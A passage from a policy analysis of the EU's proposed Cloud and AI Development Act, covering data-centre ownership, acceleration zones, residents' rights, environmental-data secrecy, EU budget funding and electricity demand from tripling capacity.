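The criterion on chips comes closest to favouring European industry, but it helps the firms that supply a data centre, not the firm that runs it. It is also easy to satisfy, because the chips can be "designed and/or manufactured" in the EU. A processor designed in California would count if it were made in a European factory. The article sets no minimum quantity, and it accepts chips used to manage the building as well as those in the servers. An American company could therefore use American processors in its servers and meet the criterion by putting European chips in the cooling controls. European chipmakers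 would gain a customer, which matters for Europe's dependence on foreign chips, but US law would still apply to the cloud service.

Under the preamble, strategic projects should address a market failure "without duplicating or crowding out private financing". This test could help European firms more than the criteria themselves. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can pay for their own data centres, so under a strict reading they would struggle to show that they need public support. Smaller European companies could show it more easily. But the test is missing from the list in Article 14, and the Commission would be largely free to decide how much weight to give it.

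### Nothing in the zones favours European owners

The rules for the zones don't mention ownership either. Ownership is not among the eight aspects governments must consider when choosing a site, and the baseline permit and 12-month limit apply to every developer. Article 11(2) requires governments to ensure that companies get resources in the zones on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms". It also forbids speculative reservation, such as holding land or power without using it, where that could impede competition.

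SOMO put the ownership complaint to the Commission before publishing its analysis in July 2026. In its reply, which SOMO published in full, the Commission accepted that operators often lease new colocation capacity to large service providers. It said the proposal contained safeguards for this reason, and cited Article 11(2), the help for small companies in Article 12 and the strategic projects in Article 14.

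These safeguards protect competition rather than European ownership. Article 11(2) could stop Microsoft from reserving half a zone's electricity for a building it has no plans to start, but this would help Google as much as a European rival. Article 12(4) requires the information point to pay particular attention to small and medium-sized companies, which amounts to advice and a dedicated channel for questions, so these companies would still have to find the money for a data centre.

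Non-discrimination might even hinder a government that wanted to favour Europeans. Amsterdam asked data centre companies to reserve part of their space for Dutch and European customers. Equinix, an American colocation company, refused. It told SOMO that choosing customers by nationality would fundamentally change its neutral, non-discriminatory business model, and that the city had raised the idea only after granting the permits. If a government made such a reservation a condition of building in a zone, a company could argue that it breached Article 11(2). It is unclear whether the company would win, because the article doesn't define "resources". Land and grid capacity surely count, but space inside a finished building may not.

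SOMO also looked at who is likely to build. Using data from Arizton, a market research firm, it found that American technology companies and colocation companies dominated the list of firms with the most planned data centres in Europe. It then examined five colocation companies with at least five planned projects each. Three are American: Digital Realty, CyrusOne and Equinix. The other two show why a European head office can mislead:

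- **DATA4** is based in France, but Brookfield Infrastructure, a company registered in Bermuda, holds all the voting rights. One of DATA4's investors says that long-term contracts with "tech giants" tie up most of its capacity.
- **Merlin Properties** is Spanish and has Banco Santander among its largest shareholders. A few tenants provide much of its data centre rent, and Meta is reportedly one of them.

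The list is useful but imperfect. Equinix told SOMO that it had 12 projects announced or under construction in the EU, twice as many as Arizton had counted, so other entries may be wrong too. Equinix also said it has more than 10,500 customers worldwide, none of which accounts for 10% of its revenue, so American ownership of a building doesn't prove that American cloud companies fill it. The evidence still supports the Committee's basic worry, because foreign firms are well placed to use the zones and the proposal gives European firms no advantage there.

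### How much Europeans would have to build

Suppose the EU has 100 units of data centre capacity, of which European companies own 15, and the total triples to 300. Whether the European share rises, making Europe less dependent, depends on who builds the 200 new units.

| European share of the new units | European capacity afterwards | Foreign capacity afterwards | European share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
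| 5% | 25 | 275 | 8.3% |
| 15% | 45 | 255 | 15% |
| 37.5% | 90 | 210 | 30% |

If Europeans build 15% of the new capacity, they keep their present share, but foreign capacity still triples from 85 units to 255. If they build only 5%, their own capacity grows by two thirds, but their share falls to 8.3%. To reach 30%, the Commission's goal for 2035, they would have to build 37.5% of the new capacity, two and a half times their present share, and foreign capacity would still more than double.

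The 15 units are based on European providers' 15% share of cloud revenue in the EU, because the European share of data centre ownership has not been measured here. The two can differ. For example, a European cloud company may rent space from Equinix, and a European property company may rent a whole building to Meta. The true starting share could be higher or lower, which would change the results. Whatever it is, the European share rises only if Europeans build a larger share of the new capacity than they own of the existing capacity.

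A projection by the consultancy McKinsey, which SOMO cites, suggests how difficult that would be. McKinsey expects the big technology companies to account for 65% of European data centre demand by 2028. If they also took 65% of the 200 new units, 70 would remain for everyone else, including smaller American firms. Europeans would need 75 to reach 30%. The comparison is rough because the 65% refers to all demand, not just new buildings, but it implies that faster permits alone would not get European providers to 30%.

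### The telecom companies' objection

Connect Europe (2026), which represents European telecom companies, supports the law as a whole but warns that the zones would mainly benefit the firms that already lead the market. It argues that smaller companies can't match the money and other resources that a few large ones can mobilise for a zone.

This could happen without any unfair behaviour. Governments may set a minimum size for the facilities in a zone. If that minimum were high, a regional company planning a 3 MW building would not qualify and would have to go through the ordinary permit procedure elsewhere, while a hyperscaler inside the zone would get its decision within 12 months. Both would have received equal treatment under Article 11(2), because the regional company never asked for anything in the zone.

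Connect Europe wants fast permits and predictable timelines for all data centres, wherever they are. It also wants the law to cover edge nodes (small computing sites close to their users) and the renovation of existing buildings. For strategic projects, it asks the Commission to take account of "resilient European-controlled cloud and AI capacity". The Commission left ownership out of Article 14. This last request would add it, and responds to the Committee's warning more directly than any of the others.

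The association's members would gain from rules that favour many small sites over a few large ones, because they own telephone exchanges all over Europe and are turning some of them into edge nodes. The wider proposal also has drawbacks. Governments can use zones to decide where data centres should go and plan power lines for them, but developers would have less reason to choose those places if permits were equally fast everywhere. People living near a site outside a zone would face the same short deadlines without the zone-wide study that is supposed to come first.

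### What residents could still influence

When a government designates a zone, Article 10(4) requires it to involve the "relevant national, regional and local authorities and entities", including telecom companies and electricity grid operators. The list does not name residents, trade unions or environmental groups. It is open-ended, so a government could invite them, but it would not have to. Residents who were not invited would have to rely on their local council to speak for them.

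They come up in Article 12, where one possible task of the single information point is to tell people about a project to increase "public acceptance" of it. The wording assumes that the project should go ahead and that people need persuading. The office's main job is to help the developer, and nothing in the article gives it the task of collecting objections or passing them on.

Other EU law fills part of this gap. The directive on strategic environmental assessment requires authorities to publish draft plans likely to affect the environment significantly and to let the public comment on them. Article 10(3) refers to that directive and requires governments to combine its assessment with the one for protected natural sites. SOMO is therefore wrong to describe the zones as a way of bypassing environmental assessment and community consultation. The proposal moves much of the assessment to an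 earlier stage and extends it to a larger area.

Assessing a whole zone would benefit residents because it would count the combined water use, noise and electricity use of every building planned there, which separate studies of each building can miss. In Paris, local groups challenged a CyrusOne data centre, arguing that the company had split the project into stages to avoid a comprehensive environmental assessment, but the court ruled for the company.

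But residents may not know that the study concerns them, because the government may be assessing an industrial estate before there is a named company, a design or a date. People usually organise when they see a planning notice for a particular building next door, and by then the baseline permit would already allow data centres on the site. They could challenge that permit in court if national law allowed it and the time limit had not passed. Otherwise they could contest only the permits the developer still needed.

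It is uncertain how much residents could still dispute, because the European Commission's text is inconsistent. Article 13 excludes "installation-specific permits" from the baseline permit without defining them, while the preamble mentions only grid connection permits as an exclusion. Residents could still dispute a good deal if the term covers cooling fan noise, water taken from rivers and generator exhaust, but almost nothing if it means little more than the grid connection. Parliament and the Council could settle this by defining the term.

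The Committee also asked for a social and environmental impact assessment before a government designates a zone, but the proposal requires the environmental assessments before the baseline permit. That permit could come after designation, when the government has already committed to the location. The proposal doesn't mention employment or health at this stage.

The Committee's other remedy, consultation on national cloud and AI strategies, also has a timing problem. Governments would have a year to adopt those strategies but only six months to designate their first zones. Trade unions and consumer groups could be discussing a strategy for data centres after the government had chosen where to put them.

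### The protests of November 2026

The first Europe-wide protests against data centres took place on 6 and 7 November 2026. The coalition behind them, Stop Dirty Data Centres, included around 100 groups from 15 countries (Turki, 2026, *Activists Across Europe Challenge Data Center Rush*). Its coordinator, Owen Espley, told Jahangir that the groups had planned 85 actions (Jahangir, 2026, *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash*).

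The number of groups is a poor guide to how many people took part. Turki described a small crowd in Berlin outside two data centre campuses on the site of a former gas plant. One passer-by said they hadn't known a data centre was there. The campuses belong to NTT Data and Virtus, both foreign multinationals, and will have more than 100 MW of capacity. For security reasons, the operator cancelled a public open day planned for that afternoon.

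The coalition wants an immediate moratorium on building large data centres until the public has decided democratically what it needs. Its grievances include noise, the loss of green space, pressure on water supplies and higher energy bills, as well as surveillance and the military use of AI. A better permit procedure could deal with noise from cooling systems, but it could not resolve objections to what the data centres are used for.

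Fabian Halfer, an urban researcher at the Berlin protest, said that the planning process slows data centres down but is also when communities can "engage and make a difference". Zone-wide permits would save time partly by giving people fewer chances to object.

Campaigners say access to the Commission was also uneven. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying and belongs to the coalition, counted 367 recorded lobbying meetings on data centre policy before the proposal came out. The Commission says it held over 100 bilateral meetings on the proposal, including some with civil society organisations. The two counts cover different subjects, and neither by itself shows who persuaded whom. SOMO says most of the public authorities, campaign groups and citizens who answered the Commission's consultation did not support the zones. The Commission replied that such answers are evidence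 but not an opinion poll, which is fair because people with strong views are the most likely to respond.

A moratorium on all large data centres would fit poorly with the Committee's aim of reducing dependence. It would stop European builders as well as American ones, leave market shares roughly unchanged and send some customers to data centres outside the EU. SOMO proposes a narrower moratorium, which would apply only to data centres that large technology companies own or mainly use. That could raise the European share, but it would also mean much less new capacity. The Committee instead wants the expansion to go ahead with conditions.

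### Secrecy and the Aarhus Convention

People who want to take part in a decision about a data centre need to know what data centres consume. EU rules from 2024 require operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use and reuse of waste heat to a European database. Article 5(5) of those rules requires the Commission and national governments to keep individual sites' figures confidential, so the public sees only national and EU totals.

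Microsoft, the trade association DigitalEurope and Video Games Europe lobbied for the clause, and the final text differs from their demands by only a couple of words, according to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*. Microsoft argued that competitors could use the figures to see where demand was strongest, and that attackers could learn how much traffic would overwhelm a site. The second argument is a good reason to hide data on network traffic, but a much less convincing one for hiding annual water consumption.

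In late September 2026 the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports challenged the secrecy under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives the public rights to environmental information, to participation in environmental decisions and to a legal remedy. The EU and all its member states are parties to it. In *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026), Lighthouse Reports says that officials hold the key environmental figures for Europe's AI data centres and won't let the public see them.

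The complaint looks strong in law. The treaty allows authorities to protect commercial secrets, but they must interpret that exception narrowly and weigh it against the public interest in disclosure. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, an analysis by London barristers written before the complaint, explains why a blanket rule is a problem. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must weigh the two interests in each case. The Compliance Committee itself later found against Slovakia, whose nuclear authority had declared whole categories of environmental information secret. Article 5(5) does much the same for data centres. The Commission could still produce documents showing that it weighed the interests carefully, though the barristers found no detailed public explanation.

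Winning would not open the database at once, because the Compliance Committee can find that the EU has broken the treaty and recommend changes but can't strike down an EU rule. Members of the European Parliament had a more direct route. Investigate Europe reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that some of them had already called the secrecy clause "unlawful". When the Commission issued a new version of the rules that kept the clause, members had until 9 November 2026 to object, according to *Write to MEPs* (2026), a WeMove Europe campaign page.

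The dispute matters for acceleration zones because, under Article 11(1) of the proposal, governments must use the same indicators when they set sustainability requirements for data centres in a zone. A government can see the data for its own territory, so it could check whether a particular building met its water limit. The people living next to the building could not check this, and they would have no way to find out whether a forecast in the zone's environmental assessment had come true.

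## Where the money would come from

The Committee is right that nobody has secured the funding for CADA. The European Commission wants to rely mainly on a fund that doesn't exist yet, within a budget that EU governments haven't agreed on. But private companies already spend heavily on data centres in Europe, and much of the expansion could go ahead without EU money. The uncertainty matters most for European firms that can't finance a data centre on their own.

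### What the Commission has promised

CADA would organise its joint research projects as Cloud and AI Leadership Initiatives. Under Article 6(3), these initiatives "may be supported" by EU programmes, so EU funding is allowed but not required.

The Commission lists the main funding sources in the financial statement attached to the proposal. The EU's next research programme, FP10, would support early research. The European Competitiveness Fund (ECF), a proposed fund for strategic technologies and industries, would then help turn the results into working products and infrastructure. Both are part of the multiannual financial framework (MFF), the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

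The Commission says it will cover the Act's costs from 2028 with money redeployed from the European Competitiveness Fund, and partly through fees. This plan is "without prejudice to the negotiations on the next MFF", the EU's long-term budget, so the negotiators can still decide otherwise. The Commission also says it cannot yet tell how much each programme would contribute.

Redeployment would pay for CADA with money taken from other projects in the ECF, and supporters of those projects are likely to resist.

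### How a budget line becomes money

EU money reaches a project in four steps:

1. The Council adopts the MFF unanimously, after Parliament has given its consent. The MFF sets a ceiling for each broad area of spending.
2. Parliament and the Council adopt a regulation for each fund, which determines what the fund can pay for.
3. Parliament and the Council adopt a budget every year, within the MFF ceilings.
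4. The Commission draws up a work programme and publishes calls for projects. Companies and research groups apply, and the Commission signs contracts with the winners and pays them, often over several years.

The ECF is still at the first step, although work on the second has begun. In June 2026 the member states agreed a partial position on the fund's rules. They left every amount open until the MFF negotiations end, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation on establishing the European Competitiveness Fund* (2026). ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on position on European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026) adds that the detailed rules also depend on the MFF deal.

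Parliament is running late. In June, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) expected a committee vote in September and a full Parliament vote in October. The industry committee did not vote until 10 November, Cuomo (2026) reported in *Eurodeputati chiedono un fondo competitività più strategico*. It backed a €264 billion budget for the fund by 61 votes to 13, with 12 abstentions.

It is unclear whether €264 billion would be an increase, because sources differ on how much the Commission proposed in July 2025. Agence Europe's *ECF should support projects with Union added value* puts the proposal at €410 billion, while the legislative tracker BILL puts it at €234.3 billion. The larger figure probably also includes the research programme.

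Cloud and AI would get only part of any of these sums, because the ECF would also pay for defence, space, health and clean industry. Parliament's draft set aside money for some digital purposes, including €14.73 billion for the digitalisation of energy infrastructure and €4 billion for digital health systems. The Committee's request to make cloud and AI infrastructure a protected priority is therefore realistic, provided enough negotiators support it.

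### Where the budget negotiations stand

EU leaders met on 26 November 2026 to negotiate the EU's long-term budget (the MFF) but gave up early the next morning. *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding* (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes how far apart they were.

The Commission had proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion. Five days before the summit, António Costa, the President of the European Council, suggested about €1.78 trillion, roughly 10% less. His plan would give "competitiveness, prosperity and security", the area that matters most for CADA, about 16% less than the Commission wanted.

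Costa's plan would still raise funding for competitiveness by 120% compared with the 2021 to 2027 budget, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026). So the ECF is likely to be large even if the Commission gets less than it asked for. How much of it would go to cloud and AI is still open.

German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Finnish Prime Minister Petteri Orpo want the EU to prioritise spending on competitiveness, and French President Emmanuel Macron called Costa's cuts a "strategic mistake". But Merz also thinks the total budget is too large. Spending more on competitiveness within a smaller budget would mean cutting farm subsidies and regional funding, which 17 governments, including those of Italy, Poland and Spain, want to protect. Merz has also made German support for the budget depend on all 27 countries helping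 to finance a loan to Ukraine, so an unrelated dispute over the loan could delay money for data centres.

Parliament wants a larger budget. Costa's figure amounts to 0.97% of the EU's gross national income, compared with the 1.11% agreed in 2020 for the current budget. Parliament's lead negotiators rejected Costa's figure as too low, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026). One of them, Siegfried Mureșan, said it could not fund new priorities such as competitiveness without affecting regional and farm spending.

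Costa wants to raise some of the money from a tax on large companies' digital services. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, warned that the United States might retaliate if the tax hit major American technology companies. European governments rely on these companies, which makes it riskier to tax them to fund alternatives.

The leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December. They said in October that a deal by the end of the year would leave enough time to pass the legislation in 2027 and start spending in January 2028. The November summit put that timetable in serious doubt, according to Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026). If the leaders miss the year-end deadline, Macron expects France's next president to take over the talks in the second half of 2027, which would leave a few months at most for everything else before January 2028. The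 EU treaties extend the old spending ceilings when there is no new MFF, but an extension would not create the ECF, which needs its own regulation.

### What it would cost to run the law

The Commission does give precise figures for its own work under CADA. They are provisional, and the largest amounts come from fees that public authorities would pay:

| € million | Operational appropriations | Staff | Fees for joint procurement | Fees for sharing cloud capacity |
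|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4.77 | 3.60 | – | – |
| 2029 | 0.73 | 3.60 | 3.03 | 2.94 |
| 2030 | 2.12 | 3.60 | 4.32 | 4.41 |
| 2031 | 0.43 | 3.60 | 6.04 | 5.88 |
| 2032 | 0.43 | 3.60 | 6.34 | 2.57 |
| 2033 | 0.43 | 3.60 | 6.66 | 2.57 |
| 2034 | 0.43 | 3.60 | 7.00 | 2.57 |
| Total | 9.3 | 25.2 | 33.4 | 20.9 |

Operational appropriations are EU budget money for activities other than staff and administration. The Commission's planned tasks include a yearly study of computing capacity and an online repository of cloud services that have earned an assurance level. Just over half of the €9.3 million is budgeted for 2028, probably because the Commission would be setting up its purchasing and sharing schemes before the fees start, but the law is unlikely to be in force by then. The Commission also left blank the table where it should list what the operational money would buy.

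The staff budget covers 25 full-time posts. The Commission would fill 15 with people it already employs and wants money for the other 10. The explanatory memorandum divides the 25 into 9 permanent or temporary officials and 16 contract staff, but the financial tables list 11 and 14. The difference is small, but it suggests the Commission finished the document in a hurry.

Authorities that buy cloud services jointly through the Commission would pay a fee averaging about 2% of what they spend. The scheme needs around €6 million a year, so at that rate they would have to buy services worth €300 million a year. If they bought more, the percentage would fall.

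Public bodies could use each other's idle servers through a network called the EuroCloud Federation. Each member would pay a fee of around €75,000 a year at first, and around €30,000 once more had joined. The Commission's revenue forecast implies about 100 members at full participation, a small fraction of the 6,400 public bodies the Commission expects the law to affect.

The budget money and the fees total about €89 million over seven years. In the impact assessment, the Commission estimated its own costs at €0.5 billion to €0.8 billion for 2027 to 2036. The difference in periods is too small to explain the gap. The larger estimate may include support for research projects, which would come out of the programmes' own budgets. Neither the memorandum nor the financial statement contains an amount for the Leadership Initiatives or for public support to data centres.

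### What tripling capacity might cost

Tripling the EU's 12.4 GW of data centre capacity would mean adding about 25 GW. If a data centre costs €10 million per megawatt to build, an assumed round number that excludes servers, the new buildings would cost about €250 billion. The total would be about €175 billion at €7 million per megawatt and about €320 billion at €13 million. Servers would add a great deal, especially in AI data centres, where the chips can cost more than the building.

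At €10 million per megawatt, the €9.3 million in operational appropriations would pay for less than one megawatt. The Commission never meant it to pay for capacity, but readers could easily mistake the financial statement for the budget of the whole expansion.

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen cited two much larger sums when EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. She said Europe plans seven AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, for about €30 billion, and needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty.

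| Amount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| €89 million | Running CADA from 2028 to 2034, including fees | Provisional forecast |
| About €30 billion | Seven AI gigafactories | Planned |
| About €250 billion | Buildings for 25 GW of new capacity, without servers | Illustration at €10 million per megawatt |
| At least €500 billion | Technological sovereignty as a whole | Von der Leyen's estimate of the need |

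The gigafactories would give computing power to European companies and researchers who need a lot of it for AI. The Commission treats them as a separate programme in its proposal and says Europe needs more cloud and data centre capacity to complement them. They would add to the EU's computing capacity, but their €30 billion isn't a budget for tripling it.

The €500 billion figure is even less suitable as an estimate of CADA's cost. It is an estimate of what Europe needs to spend on a much broader aim than data centres, and nobody has promised the money. Dividing it by the planned capacity would produce a meaningless cost per megawatt.

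### Who would pay

The Commission expects private investors, attracted by faster permits, to build most of the data centres. This is reasonable, because American cloud providers already invest €10 billion a quarter in Europe, according to Synergy Research Group. At that rate, they would spend €280 billion between 2028 and 2034. Some of that would go to the United Kingdom and some would pay for servers, so the total can't be compared directly with the €250 billion for buildings. But private investment is already on this scale, and it doesn't depend on the MFF.

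National governments could add their own money for strategic projects and for Important Projects of Common European Interest, which are large cross-border projects that several governments support together. Germany and France could afford to spend much more than Latvia or Bulgaria, so national funding might concentrate even more data centres in the countries that already have the most.

The Commission suggests that poorer regions use regional development money, which can help pay for digital infrastructure. Zhu and colleagues report that Costa's plan would cut this funding, adjusted for inflation. Governments in these regions might therefore have to choose between a data centre and the roads or railways that this money usually supports.

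The EU can also use its budget to attract private money through InvestEU, an investment programme that offers guarantees. If a project fails, the EU covers part of the loss, so a bank can lend to a company it would otherwise consider too risky. InvestEU would become part of the ECF. The member states want it to focus on higher-risk projects and pay particular attention to small and medium-sized companies, according to era.gv.at (2026), an Austrian website on European research policy. This could help a European cloud company that has good technology but can't get an ordinary loan because it has too few customers.

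Connect Europe, an association of European telecom companies, also asks the EU for funding to turn existing telecom sites into small cloud computing centres. Reusing a building may cost less than constructing a new one, though the association's members would be among the main beneficiaries.

### Could the Commission have secured the money?

The Commission has a good defence against the Committee's complaint. It describes CADA as primarily a legal framework that relies on existing or planned EU programmes for funding. Much of the act would work without a large budget. For example, a government could designate an acceleration zone, or a ministry could ask for a higher assurance level when it buys cloud services, without the ECF.

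Taken literally, the Committee's demand for secured financing was impossible to meet in autumn 2026, because the EU's budget for the years after 2027 (the next MFF) did not yet exist. The Commission could not have secured money from it, and any other law proposed in June 2026 that needs EU funding after 2027 has the same problem. If Parliament and the Council reserved money for CADA in the law itself, they would be deciding part of the MFF before the governments had agreed on the rest.

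But the Commission could have estimated how much public money the expansion needs. It forecast its own operational spending in 2034 to the nearest thousand euros, warning that the figure depended on the MFF. It could have given a rough range for data centres and research with the same warning. Without one, negotiators could cut the ECF by several billion euros and nobody would know whether CADA still had enough money.

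The Committee's request for an overview of EU financing is more realistic. The overview is meant to inform the national strategies, which will be due in early 2030 if the law enters into force in early 2029. By then the Commission should know what the MFF contains, so it would have little excuse for not publishing the overview.

### Why private money brings back the question of ownership

If the EU contributed little, the big American companies would probably keep building, because they have enough money of their own and expect demand to grow. European firms are in a weaker position. To reach the Commission's goal of a 30% market share, they might have to build about 37.5% of the new capacity. At €10 million per megawatt, that would cost some €93 billion. Over ten years, this comes to more than €9 billion a year, about 25 times what OVHcloud invested in 2025. Some European firms could rent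 space instead of building, but they would still need money for servers.

Outside investors wouldn't necessarily close this gap. Suppose a pension fund can put €500 million into one of two data centres. Microsoft has agreed to rent the first for 15 years. The second would belong to a regional cloud company whose customers have signed up for two or three years. The fund's managers have a duty to protect their members' savings, so they would probably choose the first, even if everyone making the decision was European. They would accept the regional company only if it offered a higher return or somebody else took on part of the risk.

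InvestEU guarantees are designed to take on such risk. The EU and national governments can also attach conditions to their money, such as requiring that a European company run the data centre or that European customers get part of the space. They have much less influence over a project that needs no public support. The uncertainty about the ECF therefore threatens the European share of new capacity more than the total.

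The Commission plans to track that share. Its indicators for the law include total public and private investment in EU data centres and the proportion of capacity that European providers own. But the financial statement sets no target for European ownership, and the Commission has not said what it would do if the proportion fell.

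## Whether there would be enough electricity

The Committee is right that CADA leaves open whether Europe can generate enough electricity for data centres. The proposal mostly deals with how to connect new ones to the grid. Generating enough electricity over a whole year looks expensive but achievable, though delivering it to the right places at the busiest hours looks harder.

### Three separate questions

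A country can produce plenty of electricity over a year and still be unable to supply a new data centre. Its solar panels may produce a surplus in July but nothing on a January evening, when people are cooking and heating their homes. Or it may have enough electricity at every hour, but the lines and substations near the site are full. The proposal covers these problems unevenly:

| Question | What could go wrong | What the proposal does |
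|---|---|---|
| Is there enough over a year? | Data centres need more than new power stations, wind farms and solar panels add | Encourages long-term contracts for clean power |
| Is there enough at peak hours? | A cold, windless evening leaves too little for everyone | Encourages flexible connections and storage |
| Can the grid deliver it to the site? | Nearby lines and substations have no room | Calls for an energy analysis of acceleration zones, which feeds into grid plans |

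### What governments would have to analyse

Under Article 10(2), the proposal's main duty on electricity, a government would have to analyse how much energy its current and future acceleration zones need, how this would affect greenhouse gas emissions, and what energy infrastructure they require. It would have to review the analysis at least every three years. It would also have to ensure that grid operators "take due account" of the results in their network plans, and consider building some lines before the customers arrive.

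Telling the grid operator early about a planned data centre zone could save years, because a grid connection can take far longer than building the data centre. Suppose a government wants 500 MW of data centres on the site of an old steelworks. If the grid operator learns this when the government designates the zone, it can start planning a substation straight away. Otherwise it may learn of the demand only when the first developer applies for a connection.

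Governments must carry out the analysis "where appropriate to facilitate the development of acceleration zones". The same paragraph requires one at least when they designate a zone, and the preamble says they should prepare one for each zone. A reluctant government could still rely on the quoted phrase to avoid the analysis, and Parliament and the Council could prevent this by deleting it.

Timing is another weakness. Governments would have to finish their first energy analysis within the six-month deadline for designating zones. EU electricity law requires grid operators to update their network plans at least every two years, but the zones would be reviewed only every three years. Some grid plans would therefore rely on old forecasts, even though AI can change demand quickly.

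The analysis also covers only the zones, so a government could describe their needs accurately and still miss a large data centre planned elsewhere on the same overloaded line.

### National studies and the European total

Even thorough national studies would not show whether the EU has enough electricity. Each study would show what a country's zones need, but the country wouldn't have to identify the power stations or wind farms that would supply them. The proposal's articles on data centre capacity don't require anyone to add up the national figures and compare the total with European generation.

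The total matters because countries trade electricity. Germany might plan to import from the Netherlands on a cold, windless evening, while the Netherlands plans to import from Germany. Each plan could look sound on its own, but both could fail because each depends on the other country having electricity to spare.

Article 15 would be a natural place for an EU-wide check. It requires the Commission to monitor the EU's computing capacity, customers' demand for data centre capacity, and the gap between them, but not electricity supply. Adding electricity supply would be a small amendment and would provide much of the assessment the Committee wants. The Commission could also carry out that assessment without waiting for the law.

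The European Commission recognises the risk. The preamble calls sufficient and timely energy supply "a fundamental enabling condition" for the zones, and it mentions "energy supply stress" as a possible harm from badly managed expansion. In its forecast of what would happen without the law, the Commission also assumes that the grid limits how fast data centres can grow. The Committee also wants to know how supplying data centres would affect everyone else.

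### How much electricity data centres use

Data centre capacity is a measure of power, while electricity bills and power station output depend on energy, which is power multiplied by time. This formula converts one into the other:

annual use = IT load × power usage effectiveness × average utilisation × 8,760 hours

The IT load is the power the computers can draw. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. In the European Commission's example, the PUE is 1.2, so cooling and other equipment use 0.2 units of energy for every unit the computers use. Average utilisation is the share of the IT load that the computers draw over the year, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

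For example, 1 GW of IT load with a PUE of 1.3 and 70% utilisation uses 1 × 1.3 × 0.7 × 8,760 = 7,972 gigawatt-hours a year, or about 8 terawatt-hours (TWh). That is roughly the annual use of 2.3 million homes, assuming 3,500 kilowatt-hours each.

The Commission puts the EU's present capacity at 12.4 GW. With a PUE of 1.3, the result depends heavily on utilisation:

| Average utilisation | Today (12.4 GW) | Tripled (37.2 GW) | Increase |
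|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71 TWh | 212 TWh | 141 TWh |
| 70% | 99 TWh | 297 TWh | 198 TWh |
| 90% | 127 TWh | 381 TWh | 254 TWh |

The first row is probably closest to the truth today. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2025 that data centres in Europe used about 70 TWh in 2024. The comparison is rough because the IEA's Europe is larger than the EU, and the Commission's 12.4 GW excludes data centres that companies run for their own use. Low utilisation is still plausible, since operators keep spare capacity for busy periods and breakdowns, and a new building can take years to fill.

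Utilisation could rise as AI takes up more of the capacity, since companies want to keep expensive AI chips in use. The IEA found that electricity use by data centres worldwide grew by 17% in 2025, and by 50% at sites specialising in AI, according to El Folio's *Los centros de datos podrían costar 73.560 millones a la UE* (2026). The 70% row is therefore a reasonable assumption for the early 2030s.

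The EU generates roughly 2,700 TWh of electricity a year. An extra 198 TWh would be about 7% of that, or around 1% a year if the growth took seven years. A power system that is already adding wind and solar farms could probably manage this. But Europe also wants the same new electricity to replace coal and gas and to run electric cars, heat pumps and factories. Electricity used by data centres is unavailable for those uses unless somebody builds more generation.

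### Forecasts and what they assume

The usual forecasts for 2030 don't seem to assume that the EU reaches its target by then. In 2025, the IEA's main forecast had European data centres using about 115 TWh in 2030. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that they could use over 3% of the EU's electricity by then, or more than about 81 TWh at today's level of generation. If capacity tripled by 2030, data centres would use about 212 TWh even at 50% utilisation. A government that planned its power supply around the IEA's figure would be badly prepared if the EU reached its target by then.

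The Commission's capacity forecasts for 2036 imply much higher electricity use. At 70% utilisation, the 42 GW it expects without the law would use about 335 TWh a year, and the 60 GW it expects with faster permits would use about 478 TWh. The extra 18 GW would account for 143 TWh, so most of the increase from today would happen with or without CADA. The law would add much less if those 18 GW are never built, as the earlier doubts about the 60 GW figure suggest.

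Fan, Wilson and colleagues note in *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* that few studies of data centre energy demand look more than five years ahead. A wind farm or transmission line can take longer than that to plan and build, so governments have to make some decisions before they have a reliable forecast.

Counting the projects that companies have announced gives a much higher number. *Europe’s data centre plans could hike electricity use tenfold, erasing renewable gains* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports on an Investigate Europe survey of about 2,900 active and planned data centres in 32 countries. The journalists and their partners used commercial data, operators' statements, planning documents and satellite images to estimate each site's electricity use and emissions. They found that the roughly 800 planned sites could increase data centres'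 electricity use tenfold and raise their annual greenhouse gas emissions from 17 million tonnes to around 130 million.

The tenfold figure is an upper limit and a poor forecast, because it assumes that all the planned sites will open and run at full capacity. Schmidt and Joyner say that developers are unlikely to complete them all. The survey also includes countries outside the EU. The figure is more useful as a warning to grid operators, who can't easily tell which projects are serious. If they prepare for all of them, other customers may pay for unused lines, but preparing for too few will delay real projects.

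### The Beyond Fossil Fuels report

The most direct criticism of the energy the tripling target would require came on 2 December 2026 from Beyond Fossil Fuels, a coalition of campaign groups that wants Europe's power sector to run entirely on renewables by 2035. In *Big tech/big threat* (2026), the coalition calls on the EU to pause CADA and very large data centre projects until there has been a comprehensive impact assessment. The coalition has a clear interest in the result, but readers can check much of the arithmetic.

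The calculation starts with 16.76 GW of data centre capacity, which uses 119.4 TWh a year. Tripling both gives annual consumption of 358.2 TWh in 2032, an increase of 238.8 TWh. Beyond Fossil Fuels compares this increase with Spain's annual electricity consumption, and Euronews used the comparison in the headline of *Europe's data centre boom* (2026). The two amounts are similar, though the extra demand would be spread over 27 countries.

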